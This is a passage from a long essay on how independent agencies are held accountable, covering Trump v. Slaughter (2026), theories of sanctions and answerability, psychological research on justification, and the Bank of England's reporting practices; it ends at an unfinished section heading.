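Majone wanted political interference to be visible. He accepted that elected politicians must sometimes overrule an agency, for example when an environmental measure threatens jobs, because only they have the standing to choose between such goals. But he thought they should do it openly, through a known procedure that makes overruling neither trivially easy nor prohibitively hard. A German minister who wanted to allow a merger the Cartel Office had forbidden had to weigh the office's findings against the benefits to the economy and obtain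 an opinion from a second independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely overruled the office, and when one did so for Daimler-Benz, everyone knew whom to blame. By contrast, if a British minister did soften a textile firm's pollution limits, only the regulator's name would have been on the permit.

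## The argument that accountability requires the power to remove

Majone was content for politicians to overrule an agency only rarely, as long as they did it openly. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) rests partly on a stricter view, that the people who run an agency are not accountable to the public unless an elected President can dismiss them for any reason. On this view, voters have no control over a commissioner whom the President cannot dismiss at will, even if she publishes her reasons, testifies and answers every question.

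### Two dismissals

The case closely resembled one from the 1930s. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, sat on the Federal Trade Commission and disliked much of what it did. He once called it "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". After the Democrats won the 1932 election, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to his New Deal and asked Humphrey to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt dismissed him two years into a seven-year term, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

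In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a dispute over the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, the Supreme Court held that a President could dismiss executive officers at will. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it unanimously ruled for Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the Federal Trade Commission did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and used no part of the President's executive power. Congress relied on the ruling to create many more commissions whose members were protected from dismissal at will.

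In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the commission's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and accused neither of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the commission makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes, and that all of this is executive power. The Court therefore held that the for-cause clause violated the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. It left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception on historical grounds. A separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, concerns the President's attempt to dismiss one of the bank's governors.

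### The steps of the argument

Roberts's argument about accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who carry out the law use the President's power, not their own.
2. They answer to the President only if he can dismiss them at will.
3. The President answers to the voters.
4. The power to dismiss therefore connects the officials to the voters, and a for-cause clause breaks the connection.

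James Madison called this connection a "chain of dependence" in 1789, when the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. Roberts ended his opinion with the same idea. He wrote that the President may remove subordinates who exercise his power, and concluded: "Then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President", who is himself accountable to the public.

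Humphrey's case shows the appeal of the argument. In 1932 the voters changed the government, but a commissioner from the old one could have stayed for another five years and helped decide how the new one treated business. Even if he had justified every vote to a committee of Congress, that would not have helped citizens who wanted a different policy. Humphrey, whom the for-cause clause protected, was also not a neutral expert. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Humphrey seemed to owe his seat mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with lumber companies that the commission had investigated.

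The power to dismiss is also supposed to make it clear whom to blame. Alexander Hamilton argued in the Federalist papers, essays in favour of ratifying the Constitution, that people who share executive power will blame one another when something goes wrong. Having several people in charge, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A President who can dismiss the commissioners cannot tell voters that a bad rule was not his fault, because he could have replaced the people who wrote it. If he cannot dismiss them, it would be unfair to blame him for the rule, and the voters have nobody to vote against. The argument is therefore as much about the President's accountability as the commissioners'.

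### Whose power the officials use

The first premise comes from the American Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose dissent Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, denied that this settles who may remove officials. Agencies like the Federal Trade Commission exist only because Congress created them. The only method of removal the Constitution mentions is impeachment, a power of Congress. The President must "take Care" that officials faithfully execute the laws, but Sotomayor read this as a duty and not a source of power. She also argued that Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officers, and that the founders did not want to give a President more power than a king.

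Even if Roberts was right, his premise concerns one country's constitution. The European Central Bank's powers come from a treaty, not from a president. A general theory would need a broader premise, perhaps that officials who make binding decisions must get their power from someone the public elected. American commissioners meet that condition, since an elected Congress gave them their powers by statute. The broader premise is plausible, but it does not require the elected overseer to be a president rather than a legislature.

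Gorsuch raised a different difficulty. He agreed that the President must control executive power, but he thought Congress had also given the commissions a great deal of legislative and judicial power, possibly because it assumed that no President would control them. The President now controls those powers too. Gorsuch warned that a company that has fallen out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and an in-house trial at a third. He wanted the courts to return these powers to Congress and to independent judges. Until that happens, the ruling gives one elected person control of powers that, on Gorsuch's reading of the Constitution, no President should have.

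### What dismissal adds to an explanation

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "answer to" means. If it means to explain and justify, the premise is false, because the commissioners already had to do both before the ruling.

If being accountable means obeying, the premise is close to true, and the justices of 1935 would have agreed. They observed that someone who serves at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". They saw this as a reason to protect the commissioners from dismissal, whereas Roberts saw it as a reason to remove that protection. The two Courts disagreed about whether a President should control the commission, but both assumed that the power to dismiss would give him control.

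A for-cause clause still lets the President dismiss a commissioner for neglect or misconduct, so the argument depends on the premise that disagreement alone must be enough for removal. This is a serious claim about general policy, which voters may reasonably expect an election to change. It is less convincing when a commission judges a particular company, because a commissioner who could lose her post over the case has a reason to decide it as the President would like. Sotomayor began her dissent with this worry, writing that some decisions should not depend only on who is in office, and still less on whom those in office favour.

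Hamilton did not clearly support dismissal at will either. He wanted a single President, but he also wrote in Federalist No. 77 that the Senate would have to consent "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. He thought this would limit the upheaval among officials when the President changed. Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had accepted that removal was part of the President's power. If Sotomayor's reading is correct, Hamilton saw no contradiction between having one person to blame and limiting that person's power to dismiss.

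Hamilton's warning about blame concerned a presidency shared among several people or tied to a council. Roberts extended it to commissions, reasoning that assistants who can use the President's power against his wishes are in effect sharing his office. But voters can blame a commission that decides for itself, just as they could blame the head of the food agency. Their difficulty is that they cannot act on that blame, and Roberts relies on the President to do that for them.

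### The link from the President to the voters

Voters choose a President every four years, and that one vote has to cover taxes, wars and the conduct of every agency. Someone who likes the President's foreign policy but objects to a merger that the Federal Trade Commission allowed cannot vote on the two separately. Most voters will never have heard of the merger. A President therefore has little reason to expect to lose an election over one agency's decision.

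A president has less reason to heed voters in his second term, because the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Trump dismissed Slaughter about two months into his second term, so voters cannot punish him for it by refusing to re-elect him.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a second-term President still cares about congressional elections, his party's next candidate and his reputation. Hamilton counted "the restraints of public opinion" among the advantages of having one person in charge. They can add that a weak link to the voters is better than none. Both replies are fair, but they support a weaker conclusion than Roberts's. The power to dismiss makes an agency accountable to the public on the few matters conspicuous enough to affect an election or a President's standing. On everything else, the agency has to satisfy the President, who may not want what the public wants.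 Gorsuch, although he joined the majority, wrote that electoral accountability is good but "cannot be the only thing".

### Subservience to Congress

Roberts also denied that for-cause clauses had ever freed the commissions from politicians. He argued that officers who no longer depend on the President often become more subservient to Congress. He cited Kagan's 2001 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, which made much the same point, although Kagan was now among the dissenters.

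But if the commissions were subservient to Congress, elected politicians already had influence over them, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts's other description of them as a "headless fourth branch" of government. He could still object that Congress is the wrong overseer, because hundreds of members share responsibility for what it does and most Americans cannot vote for or against a committee chair who pressures an agency in private. This is a better objection than subservience, but it concerns how clearly voters can assign blame, and it concedes that elected politicians had influence all along.

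Roberts did not measure how much Congress directed the commissions. Moe's findings on the National Labor Relations Board, whose members also had for-cause protection, suggest that Congress influenced the board but did not control it.

### The ruling and the theory

These objections to the accountability argument do little to weaken the constitutional ruling, which rests mainly on text and history. Roberts relied on the clause giving the President executive power, the decisions of the first Congress in 1789, the practice of early Presidents and the *Myers* case.

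Sotomayor challenged him on the same ground. She pointed out that Congress had protected the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and that Congresses and Presidents of both parties had since created dozens of similar agencies. She thought such a long practice deserved great weight. Roberts replied that popularity does not make an arrangement constitutional. His example was the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress had adopted nearly 300 of these vetoes over 50 years before the Court ruled against them in 1983.

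Whether the Constitution allows for-cause removal clauses is a separate question from whether insulated agencies are accountable. Proof that no voter had ever punished a President for a decision of the Federal Trade Commission would not show that the Constitution allows these clauses, nor would proof that the first Congress had left the question of removal open show that the agencies are accountable.

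The ruling relies on the theory only where Roberts infers the power to dismiss from the Constitution's structure, because that inference assumes that officials cannot be accountable unless they can be dismissed. If the assumption is wrong, the ruling loses some but not all of its support. The history of 1789 is irrelevant to a country designing an agency under a different constitution, so there the theory has to be justified without it.

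### The same idea in an executive order

Trump had already put the theory into administrative form in February 2025, a month before he dismissed Slaughter, by signing Executive Order 14215. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), contains the same steps as Roberts's argument. The Constitution gives the President executive power, the people elect him, and officials are accountable to the people when he supervises and controls them. But the order relies on means of control other than dismissal:

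- Independent agencies must send their significant rules to a White House office for review before they publish them. President Reagan's 1981 order had exempted independent agencies.
- The President's budget director sets performance standards for the heads of these agencies, and may stop them spending money on particular activities where the law allows it.
- Each agency must have a White House liaison, and its chair must regularly coordinate policy with the President's advisers.
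- The legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General bind every employee of the executive branch.

The rule about legal interpretations affects answerability as well as control. A commission that reads its statute differently from the Attorney General needs permission to defend its reading in court. Judges may therefore hear the administration's reasons for a decision and never learn what the commission thought.

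The order does not require agencies to explain more to Congress, the courts or the public. Yet the full title of the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025), includes the aim of restoring "a Government that Answers to the American People". Here "answers to" means something like "obeys, through the President". The order exempts monetary policy, although interest rates affect voters as much as most of the rules it covers.

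### What the public thinks

Some judges also claim that presidential control gives agencies their legitimacy. According to Feinstein and Walters in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, most of the justices believe that only presidential control can credibly secure agencies' legitimacy in the public's eyes. Legitimacy in this sense differs from accountability, because people may accept the authority of officials they cannot remove. But researchers can at least test whether the public sees agencies as the justices suppose.

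The legal scholar Brian Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, did so in experiments with 9,078 Americans, half of whom had voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden. Each participant read about one decision: a ban on most loans with annual interest above 36%, a ten-hour limit on truck drivers' working day, or a relaxation of pollution limits for power plants. Feinstein varied what participants learned about how the agency had reached the decision.

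In the "expertise" version, the agency had hired its staff for their training, politicians could not dismiss them for disagreeing, and the staff had written a technical report. In the "participation" version, the agency had invited comments from the public and replied to them. In the "presidential" version, the President could dismiss the agency's head at any time for any reason, had called for the policy in a speech, and had his aides approve it. A comparison group read a neutral text of similar length about how agencies issue rules. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

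| Decision | Neutral text | Expertise | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on high-interest loans | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Limit on truck drivers' hours | 5.57 | 5.76 | 5.68 |
| Weaker pollution limits | 3.42 | 3.65 | 3.56 |

Expertise raised the average rating by about 0.2 points in all three cases. The differences were statistically significant but small, between a ninth and a seventh of a standard deviation. The effects of participation were smaller, and none was statistically significant at the usual level when compared with the neutral text. Presidential involvement had no consistent effect.

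These results are less favourable to independent commissions than they may appear. The protected experts were civil servants, not commissioners with fixed terms. The expertise version also combined their job security with hiring on merit and a technical report, so we cannot tell which of the three raised the ratings. Feinstein added the neutral-text group in 2023, a year after testing the other versions, though the expertise version had a slightly larger advantage over the original comparison group, which had read only the bare facts. The content of the agency's decision seems to have mattered far more than how the agency made it. The pollution decision scored about two points lower than the others in every version, and Feinstein suggested this was because people disliked the policy.

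In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2025) examined accountability rather than legitimacy, in experiments with more than five thousand people. Some read about an agency whose leaders the President could appoint and dismiss and whose decisions he could review, while others read about an insulated agency. Those who read about presidential control were no more likely to see the agency as accountable.

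There is also some evidence that people value explanations. Feinstein describes an experiment by another legal scholar, Edward Stiglitz, in which one person decided how to divide a resource. Participants were more likely to judge the decision fair and honest when that person had to give a reason for it.

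## Whether an account without sanctions counts as accountability

Roberts treated dismissal as the penalty that makes an official accountable. Defenders of insulated agencies therefore have to argue either that other penalties can replace it or that accountability does not require a penalty. The second argument conflicts with how people usually use the word. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2005) quotes the public management scholar Robert Behn, who wrote that people who try to hold someone accountable "are usually planning some kind of punishment".

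### Explaining, punishing and putting things right

The political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999), in *Conceptualizing Accountability*, divided accountability into answerability and enforcement, which is the capacity of overseers to punish officials who violate their duties. He regarded an arrangement without enforcement as a weak or diminished form of accountability, but did not exclude it from accountability altogether. If an inquiry exposes a bribe, and the official who took it keeps his job and the money, other officials learn that exposure brings no punishment.

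Richard Mulgan, a political scientist in Australia, treated rectification as a core part of accountability in *Holding Power to Account* (2003). Rectification includes punishing the culprit, compensating the victims and changing the decision. In the dairy case, the people who fell ill might care more about damages and a return to longer visits than about the career of the agency's head. Mulgan's version brings accountability closer to controllability, because a forum that can correct a decision can to that extent overrule the agency. Bovens required only that a sanction be possible, reasoning that without that possibility the official is merely passing on information.

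The political theorist Mark Philp argued in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009) that an official is accountable for something if somebody can require her to explain and justify it. He treated the power to punish her for what she did as a separate arrangement, which a legislature may add or leave out. Philp thought people commonly inflate the concept of accountability, and that some ways of combining it with democracy seriously harm politics. His narrow definition also makes it easier for researchers to ask whether explanation works better with or without punishment, which is an awkward question if accountability includes punishment by definition.

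Lindberg's position falls between Philp's and Schedler's, since he required only that a forum be able to punish officials who don't explain themselves. He criticised a definition of "societal accountability" that left out sanctions, because officials would then disclose only what they were comfortable disclosing and would in effect hold themselves to account. In practice, Philp's position may be nearly the same as Lindberg's, because a committee can't require a witness to explain herself if it can do nothing when she stays at home.

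### Three cases

Suppose a tax office wrongly fines a shopkeeper. An ombudsman can demand the file and an explanation, and report publicly that the office was wrong, but cannot order a refund.

Truth commissions investigate the crimes of a former regime, usually without the power to convict anyone. Chile's commission of 1990 could not compel anybody to testify, so the officers who stayed away were not accountable even by Philp's test. South Africa's commission, established under a 1995 law, could summon witnesses. It offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their politically motivated crimes. Those who hid something could still be prosecuted, though few were. The penalty was therefore for concealing a crime rather than for committing it, which is almost exactly Lindberg's condition.

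In the last case, the head of the food agency tells the committee candidly why she shortened the visits, and nothing happens to her. If members could have punished her and restored the longer visits, but accepted her reasons, the hearing meets every definition of accountability. Suppose instead that they think she was reckless but have no power to punish her or restore the longer visits.

| Test | Ombudsman | South African commission | Candid official, powerless committee |
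|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can require an explanation | Met | Met | Met if she had to attend |
| Somebody can punish silence | Met if a court will enforce his requests | Met | Met only if she would have paid for refusing |
| Consequences are possible | Met, because the report may embarrass the tax office | Met | Met, because the hearing may damage her reputation |
| Somebody can punish the conduct | Weak form | Weak form, once amnesty is granted | Weak form |
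| Somebody can put the matter right | Only if parliament or a court follows up | In part, since the commission recommended reparations | Only if somebody else can restore the longer visits |

The official's candour conceals how weak her committee is. Only a witness with something to hide would reveal whether it can make anyone talk.

Under Bovens's test, giving an account counts as accountability only if consequences are possible. Almost any public finding can embarrass somebody, so the test would exclude little more than a secret hearing or an agency with no reputation to lose. Knowing that an agency passes is therefore little help in predicting its behavior, which depends on the particular penalties it faces and whether its leaders mind them.

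### Choosing people who need little punishment

Mansbridge questioned whether sanctions deserve so much attention. Standard principal–agent theory assumes that officials would act differently if nobody threatened them. She proposed a "selection model" for cases where the candidate already wants, for her own reasons, to do what the principal wants, and the principal has good information about those reasons. In such cases, choosing the official carefully and then leaving her mostly alone takes less effort than appointing someone who needs constant watching. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, added that the model is efficient when officials face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. The heads of many independent agencies fit that description, and so would the head of an AGI authority.

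Close control may also spoil a good official's work. Mansbridge cites an experiment in which people worked on puzzles in three sessions. The experimenter paid nobody in the first session and paid one group for each completed puzzle in the second. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and the group that had been paid did fewer puzzles than the others, apparently because the money had displaced their enjoyment. This is weak evidence about public officials, however, because the experiment offered rewards and did not threaten anyone with a penalty.

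Mansbridge still wanted officials to explain themselves, ideally in a two-way exchange that she called "deliberative accountability", in which citizens can press their questions and officials learn how a policy works in practice. She also kept "a modicum" of monitoring and sanctioning, because a system that relies on goodwill can break down once people see that dishonesty goes unpunished.

The selection model does not fully suit an insulated agency. For elected representatives, Mansbridge required that voters be able to keep a good one and remove a bad one fairly easily. A fixed term with a for-cause clause makes removal hard, so a bad appointment can last for years. Whoever makes the appointment may also want something different from what the public wants. If Gorsuch was right that Humphrey owed his seat mainly to party loyalty, the selection had failed before the question of removing him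 arose.

### Penalties short of removal

When nobody can dismiss an official over policy, other penalties remain:

- **Refusal of reappointment** hurts the official personally, but only if her term is renewable. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so nobody can use this penalty against them.
- **A budget cut** also punishes staff who had nothing to do with the decision.
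- **Narrower powers** take away the function that the agency misused.
- **Reversal by a court** costs the agency the work that went into an unlawful decision.
- **Public censure** is quick and cheap, and any committee, auditor or newspaper can attempt it. It has no formal effect.
- **Loss of standing among peers** may cost an official influence in her field and perhaps her next job.

A legislature can penalize an agency through decisions about reappointment, budgets and powers, but it can also use those decisions to control the agency. Insulating the agency from control therefore weakens these penalties too. The remaining sanctions are mainly public censure and those imposed by courts and peers.

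Mansbridge had some confidence in peers. She argued that members of a profession who believe in its norms will watch one another, and that even those who care only about their network's reputation have a reason to keep colleagues up to standard. But concern for reputation might also lead inspectors to help a careless colleague cover up a mistake rather than report him.

### The reputations that agencies defend

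Public censure and the disapproval of peers work mainly by damaging reputations. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter built a theory of regulation around reputation in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration. He defined an organisation's reputation as the beliefs that networks of audiences hold about its distinctive abilities, roles and obligations. A drug regulator's audiences include companies, doctors, patients, scientists and politicians. Some may judge the agency by its results, and others by its technical skill, morals or respect for procedure.

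The Food and Drug Administration's reputation improved greatly in the early 1960s because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. A strong reputation brings an agency allies and makes politicians reluctant to attack it, so its leaders have a reason to behave well even if nobody can dismiss them.

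Madalina Busuioc and Martin Lodge applied the theory to accountability in *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (2016). They argued that officials give accounts largely to manage their reputations, by showing various audiences that they do their jobs competently. This helps explain why some agencies volunteer for scrutiny that no law requires, which is puzzling if accountability is only a burden that principals impose. It also helps explain why some overseers barely use their powers, since they too have reputations to manage and a legislator earns little credit for reading a dull report carefully.

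Reputation is a useful sanction only where the agency wants to be known for something the public needs. Suppose the leaders of the food agency take most pride in its laboratory. They might reply at length to a scientist who criticises a testing method but ignore shoppers who complain about inspections. This would defend the agency's reputation among scientists, and perhaps produce good science, but it would not make the dairies safer.

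Concern for its reputation can also lead an agency to guard against one kind of mistake more than another. If a drug regulator approves a dangerous medicine, the victims can be identified and tell their stories on television. If it delays a good one, most of the patients who would have benefited never find out. A regulator that cares about its reputation therefore has more reason to avoid hasty approvals than needless delays, regardless of which kills more people.

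### How having to explain affects judgement

A duty to explain might also change an official's decision, because she knows that she will have to defend it. Psychologists have tested this in a setting close to Philp's minimal case. Typically, the researcher tells some participants that they will have to justify a judgement to another person, and tells the rest that nobody will ask. The audience usually has no formal power to punish the participants.

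In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and found that a duty to explain can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People thought most carefully and self-critically if they learned of the duty before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about how people reached their judgement rather than what they concluded.

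The experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) helps to explain why the audience's views matter. It tested three predictions about people who have to justify their opinions, and the results supported all of them:

- People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, take the easy course and move towards its views.
- Those who do not know what the audience thinks consider the question from several sides.
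- People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said, which psychologists call "bolstering".

Tetlock describes the response to an audience of unknown views as "preemptive self-criticism", because people try to anticipate objections.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1983, Tetlock had participants read the evidence in a criminal case, in different orders, and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Participants who were told before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this bias, but those told only afterwards did not. If the duty to explain had changed only what people said, the late warning should have worked about as well as the early one, so the duty seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

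The case for asking about the process is less secure. Asking an official how she decided seems fairer and more useful than judging her only by results, since she may suffer for bad luck. But in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested whether people who had to justify their process would rely less on remembered cases and more on weighing the evidence by rules. The participants neither changed their strategy nor became more accurate.

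Hoffmann and colleagues report that earlier results were mixed. In one study, people who had to justify their process often used more of the relevant information, but also more irrelevant information. In another, people who had to do so performed better only on tasks that required deliberately weighing several pieces of information, not on tasks best solved by recalling similar cases. A duty to explain might therefore help a board weighing a licence application more than an experienced inspector who recognises a failing dairy because it resembles others she has seen.

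Experiments with professionals are more discouraging. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part. Having to account for themselves could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information, much as the reputational theory would predict for a public agency.

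Politicians may react even worse. In survey experiments, the public administration scholars Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan asked Danish politicians and members of the public to evaluate policy information. Politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing political attitudes and less on the information, which made mistakes more likely. Politicians are used to defending positions in public, so being asked for reasons may have led them to argue a case instead of examining it. Many agency heads, though not politicians, have had just as much practice defending positions in public.

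A review by Hall (2015) cites other research that linked accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance reviews and more stereotyping of older people. Aleksovska (2019) listed 266 experiments from 211 studies published up to 2016, including work on auditors, negotiators and people who judge job applicants. Few of the people studied had as much at stake as the head of an agency, or faced as many audiences at once.

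These findings partly support Philp, since a duty to explain can improve judgement even when the audience cannot impose a formal penalty. They do not show that explanation works when nothing is at stake, because participants presumably wanted to avoid looking foolish, and a wide definition of "sanction" would include that embarrassment.

Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. They do so, he said, only when people respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The head of the food agency had shortened the visits two years before the committee called her in, so she was already committed to her view. If the committee's chair had denounced the change on television before the hearing, she would also have known his. An expert panel that questioned her before she made the change, without revealing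 its opinion, would have had a better chance of improving the decision.

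## Published reasons and targets: how central banks give account without taking orders

According to Tetlock's research, a duty to explain improves judgement under certain conditions, and central banks come closer to meeting them than most agencies do. Members of a rate-setting committee know before each meeting that they will have to defend the outcome, and many economists outside the bank follow the same figures. In most rich countries, politicians normally may not tell the committee what rate to choose, but they and the public get far more explanation from the central bank than from most other agencies.

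A central bank may be free to choose its goal, its methods, or both. The Bank of England chooses only its methods. The government gives it an inflation target, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, which influences other interest rates in the economy.

### What central banks publish

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | 2%, set by the government | 2%, chosen by the bank under goals set by Congress | 2%, chosen by the bank under a treaty |
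| Record of the meeting | Minutes, on the day of the decision | Minutes, after three weeks | A summary, after about four weeks |
| Votes | By name | By name | No names |
| Forecasts | The committee's | Each member's, without names | The staff's |
| Transcripts | After eight years | After five years | None |
| Regular hearings | The Treasury Committee questions the governor and other members | The chair testifies twice a year in each house | The president appears four times a year |

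An agency that sets its own target can choose an easy one, so it matters who sets it. In Britain, the finance minister, known as the Chancellor of the Exchequer, sets the target for the Bank of England. *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) told the Bank to aim for 2% inflation in consumer prices "at all times". Reeves's successor as Chancellor, John Healey, kept that target in October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). The Office for National Statistics measures inflation, so the Bank doesn't control that figure either. The European Central Bank, by contrast, defines price stability itself. It first defined it as inflation below 2%, which left unclear how low was too low, and adopted a 2% target in 2021.

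Published forecasts show what a committee believed when it made its decision. Without them, critics would struggle to tell a bad decision from bad luck, and the bank could claim that nobody had seen the trouble coming. Castañeda and Romero, in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, point out that a year before inflation peaked at 11.1% in 2022, the Bank's central forecast was for a peak of 4–5%. They think the Bank should have heeded the rapid growth of the money supply in 2020. Economists disagree about how much that growth mattered, but Castañeda and Romero could measure the Bank's error because it had published its forecast.

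Published votes can show outsiders that a policy is gaining support inside the committee months before it is adopted. In April 2026, Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, was the only member who wanted to raise rates. Megan Greene joined him in June, as LBC's *Bank of England boss insists it is 'not complacent'* reported, and by September Catherine Mann had too (Khaleej Times' *Bank of England shifts tone toward rate hikes* (2026)). On 5 November the committee voted eight to one to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%.

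Published reasons let outsiders check whether a bank is applying the test it said it would apply. In May 2026 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, defended tolerating above-target inflation for a while to support a weak economy. He said this tolerance would weaken if "second-round effects" began to emerge, according to Nation.Cymru's *Bank of England can tolerate inflation above 2% target, says Bailey*. These effects occur when workers and firms respond to more expensive energy by raising wages and other prices. In September the committee said it had found little evidence of them, in a statement reproduced in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026). But it had also decided not to wait too long for such evidence, because the effects take time to appear. The committee had to explain why it had made the test stricter, and its reason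 was that the risk grew the longer energy prices stayed high.

At a hearing, legislators choose the questions. American law has required the Federal Reserve to report to Congress twice a year since the 1970s. The European Central Bank's president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, in hearings called the Monetary Dialogue. In Britain, members of the rate-setting committee also send MPs their own written accounts of their year. *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (Taylor, 2026) is one such account, by an external member, an economist from outside the Bank's staff. These reports make it harder for members to avoid explaining their own views by pointing to a collective decision.

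### The governor's open letter

If inflation rises above 3% or falls below 1%, the governor must write to the Chancellor. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next meeting, so that the committee has time to decide what to do. If inflation is still outside that range after three months, the governor must write again. Bailey, the governor, had to write in April 2026, after inflation reached 3.3% in March. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the letter must cover five matters, which the table compares with what Bailey (2026) wrote.

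| Required | Bailey's account in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The outlook, and why inflation has missed the target | Conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices. Prices of services had also risen by 4.5% in a year. Inflation would average 3.3% in the third quarter and then rise further. |
| The action the committee is taking | It had kept Bank Rate at 3.75%. |
| How long the return to 2% should take | "The medium term", with no date |
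| How the committee has weighed inflation against economic output | He wrote that shocks will sometimes move inflation away from the target, and listed factors the committee considers, but did not mention a trade-off with output. |
| How this meets the government's objectives | Policy aimed for 2% in a way that would also support growth and jobs. |

Bailey said that energy prices had directly added 0.3 percentage points to inflation, and that the average price of petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 in April. He predicted inflation of 3.3% for the third quarter and admitted that the Bank's February forecast had been 1.4 points lower. Readers could later check the new forecast against the monthly figures in cash.ch's *Britische Inflation steigt überraschend stark auf 3,5 Prozent*, which average about 3.2% for that quarter.

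Bailey was much vaguer about the choices the committee had made. "The medium term" could mean almost anything, as the economist Paul Ormerod complained shortly afterwards in *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor* (2026). Ormerod argued that on the Bank's own scenarios, inflation would not be under control until 2028. Bailey explained the trade-off between inflation and output in his May speech, but not in the letter that was supposed to cover it.

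The Chancellor can say whether she thinks the committee has struck the right balance, but she cannot order a different interest rate in normal times or dismiss the governor for missing the target. Reeves answered Bailey on the day he wrote, acknowledging his forecast and blaming the "Iran war" for higher energy costs (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026). She had also replied on the same day in June 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025), and again that September and December. Officials presumably see the letters in advance, but such a fast reply leaves Parliament and outside economists no time to challenge the explanation before the minister responds. The exchange is therefore more useful to Parliament and economists than to her. The governor also copies the letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose members can question him about it.

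The letters were meant to be routine. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would miss the target by enough to require one perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the first took ten years to arrive, as ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) recounts. Letters are now common, and Bailey and Healey exchanged another pair in September 2026, after inflation reached 3.1% in August. Each letter probably embarrasses the Bank less than the last. Inflation has been above the target in all but three months of the past five years, and no governor has lost his post over it.

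### Buiter, Issing and the euro

A public quarrel over how much a central bank should publish began in 1999, the first year of the euro. Willem Buiter, an economist who then sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, attacked the new European Central Bank in an article called *Alice in Euroland*. He wanted it to publish minutes, individual votes and its inflation forecast. He argued that without them, outsiders could not properly judge a body that had enormous power and answered to no government.

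Otmar Issing, the bank's chief economist, replied in an article subtitled *Willem in Euroland*. He objected mainly to publishing votes. The heads of the national central banks sit on the European Central Bank's Governing Council, where they are supposed to decide for the whole euro area. If the bank published their votes, Issing argued, people would examine them by nationality. A governor from a country in recession who voted to raise rates would face an angry press and government at home, and might vote differently next time.

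He also denied that more documents always meant more transparency. The bank's president already explained each decision at a press conference soon after the meeting, well before most central banks published their minutes. A published forecast could mislead people into thinking the council followed it mechanically, when members also considered other evidence.

The bank later gave Buiter part of what he wanted. It began to publish staff projections in 2000 and summaries of its meetings in 2015, but it still doesn't publish who cast each vote or made each argument. Publishing names can weaken insulation, because a government that cannot give a governor orders may still be able to punish him for a vote it can see. But when the bank withholds names, nobody outside the room can find out whether a governor voted for his own country's benefit. Issing's worry about national pressure applies much less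 to the Bank of England, where no member represents a region.

### When the transcripts came out

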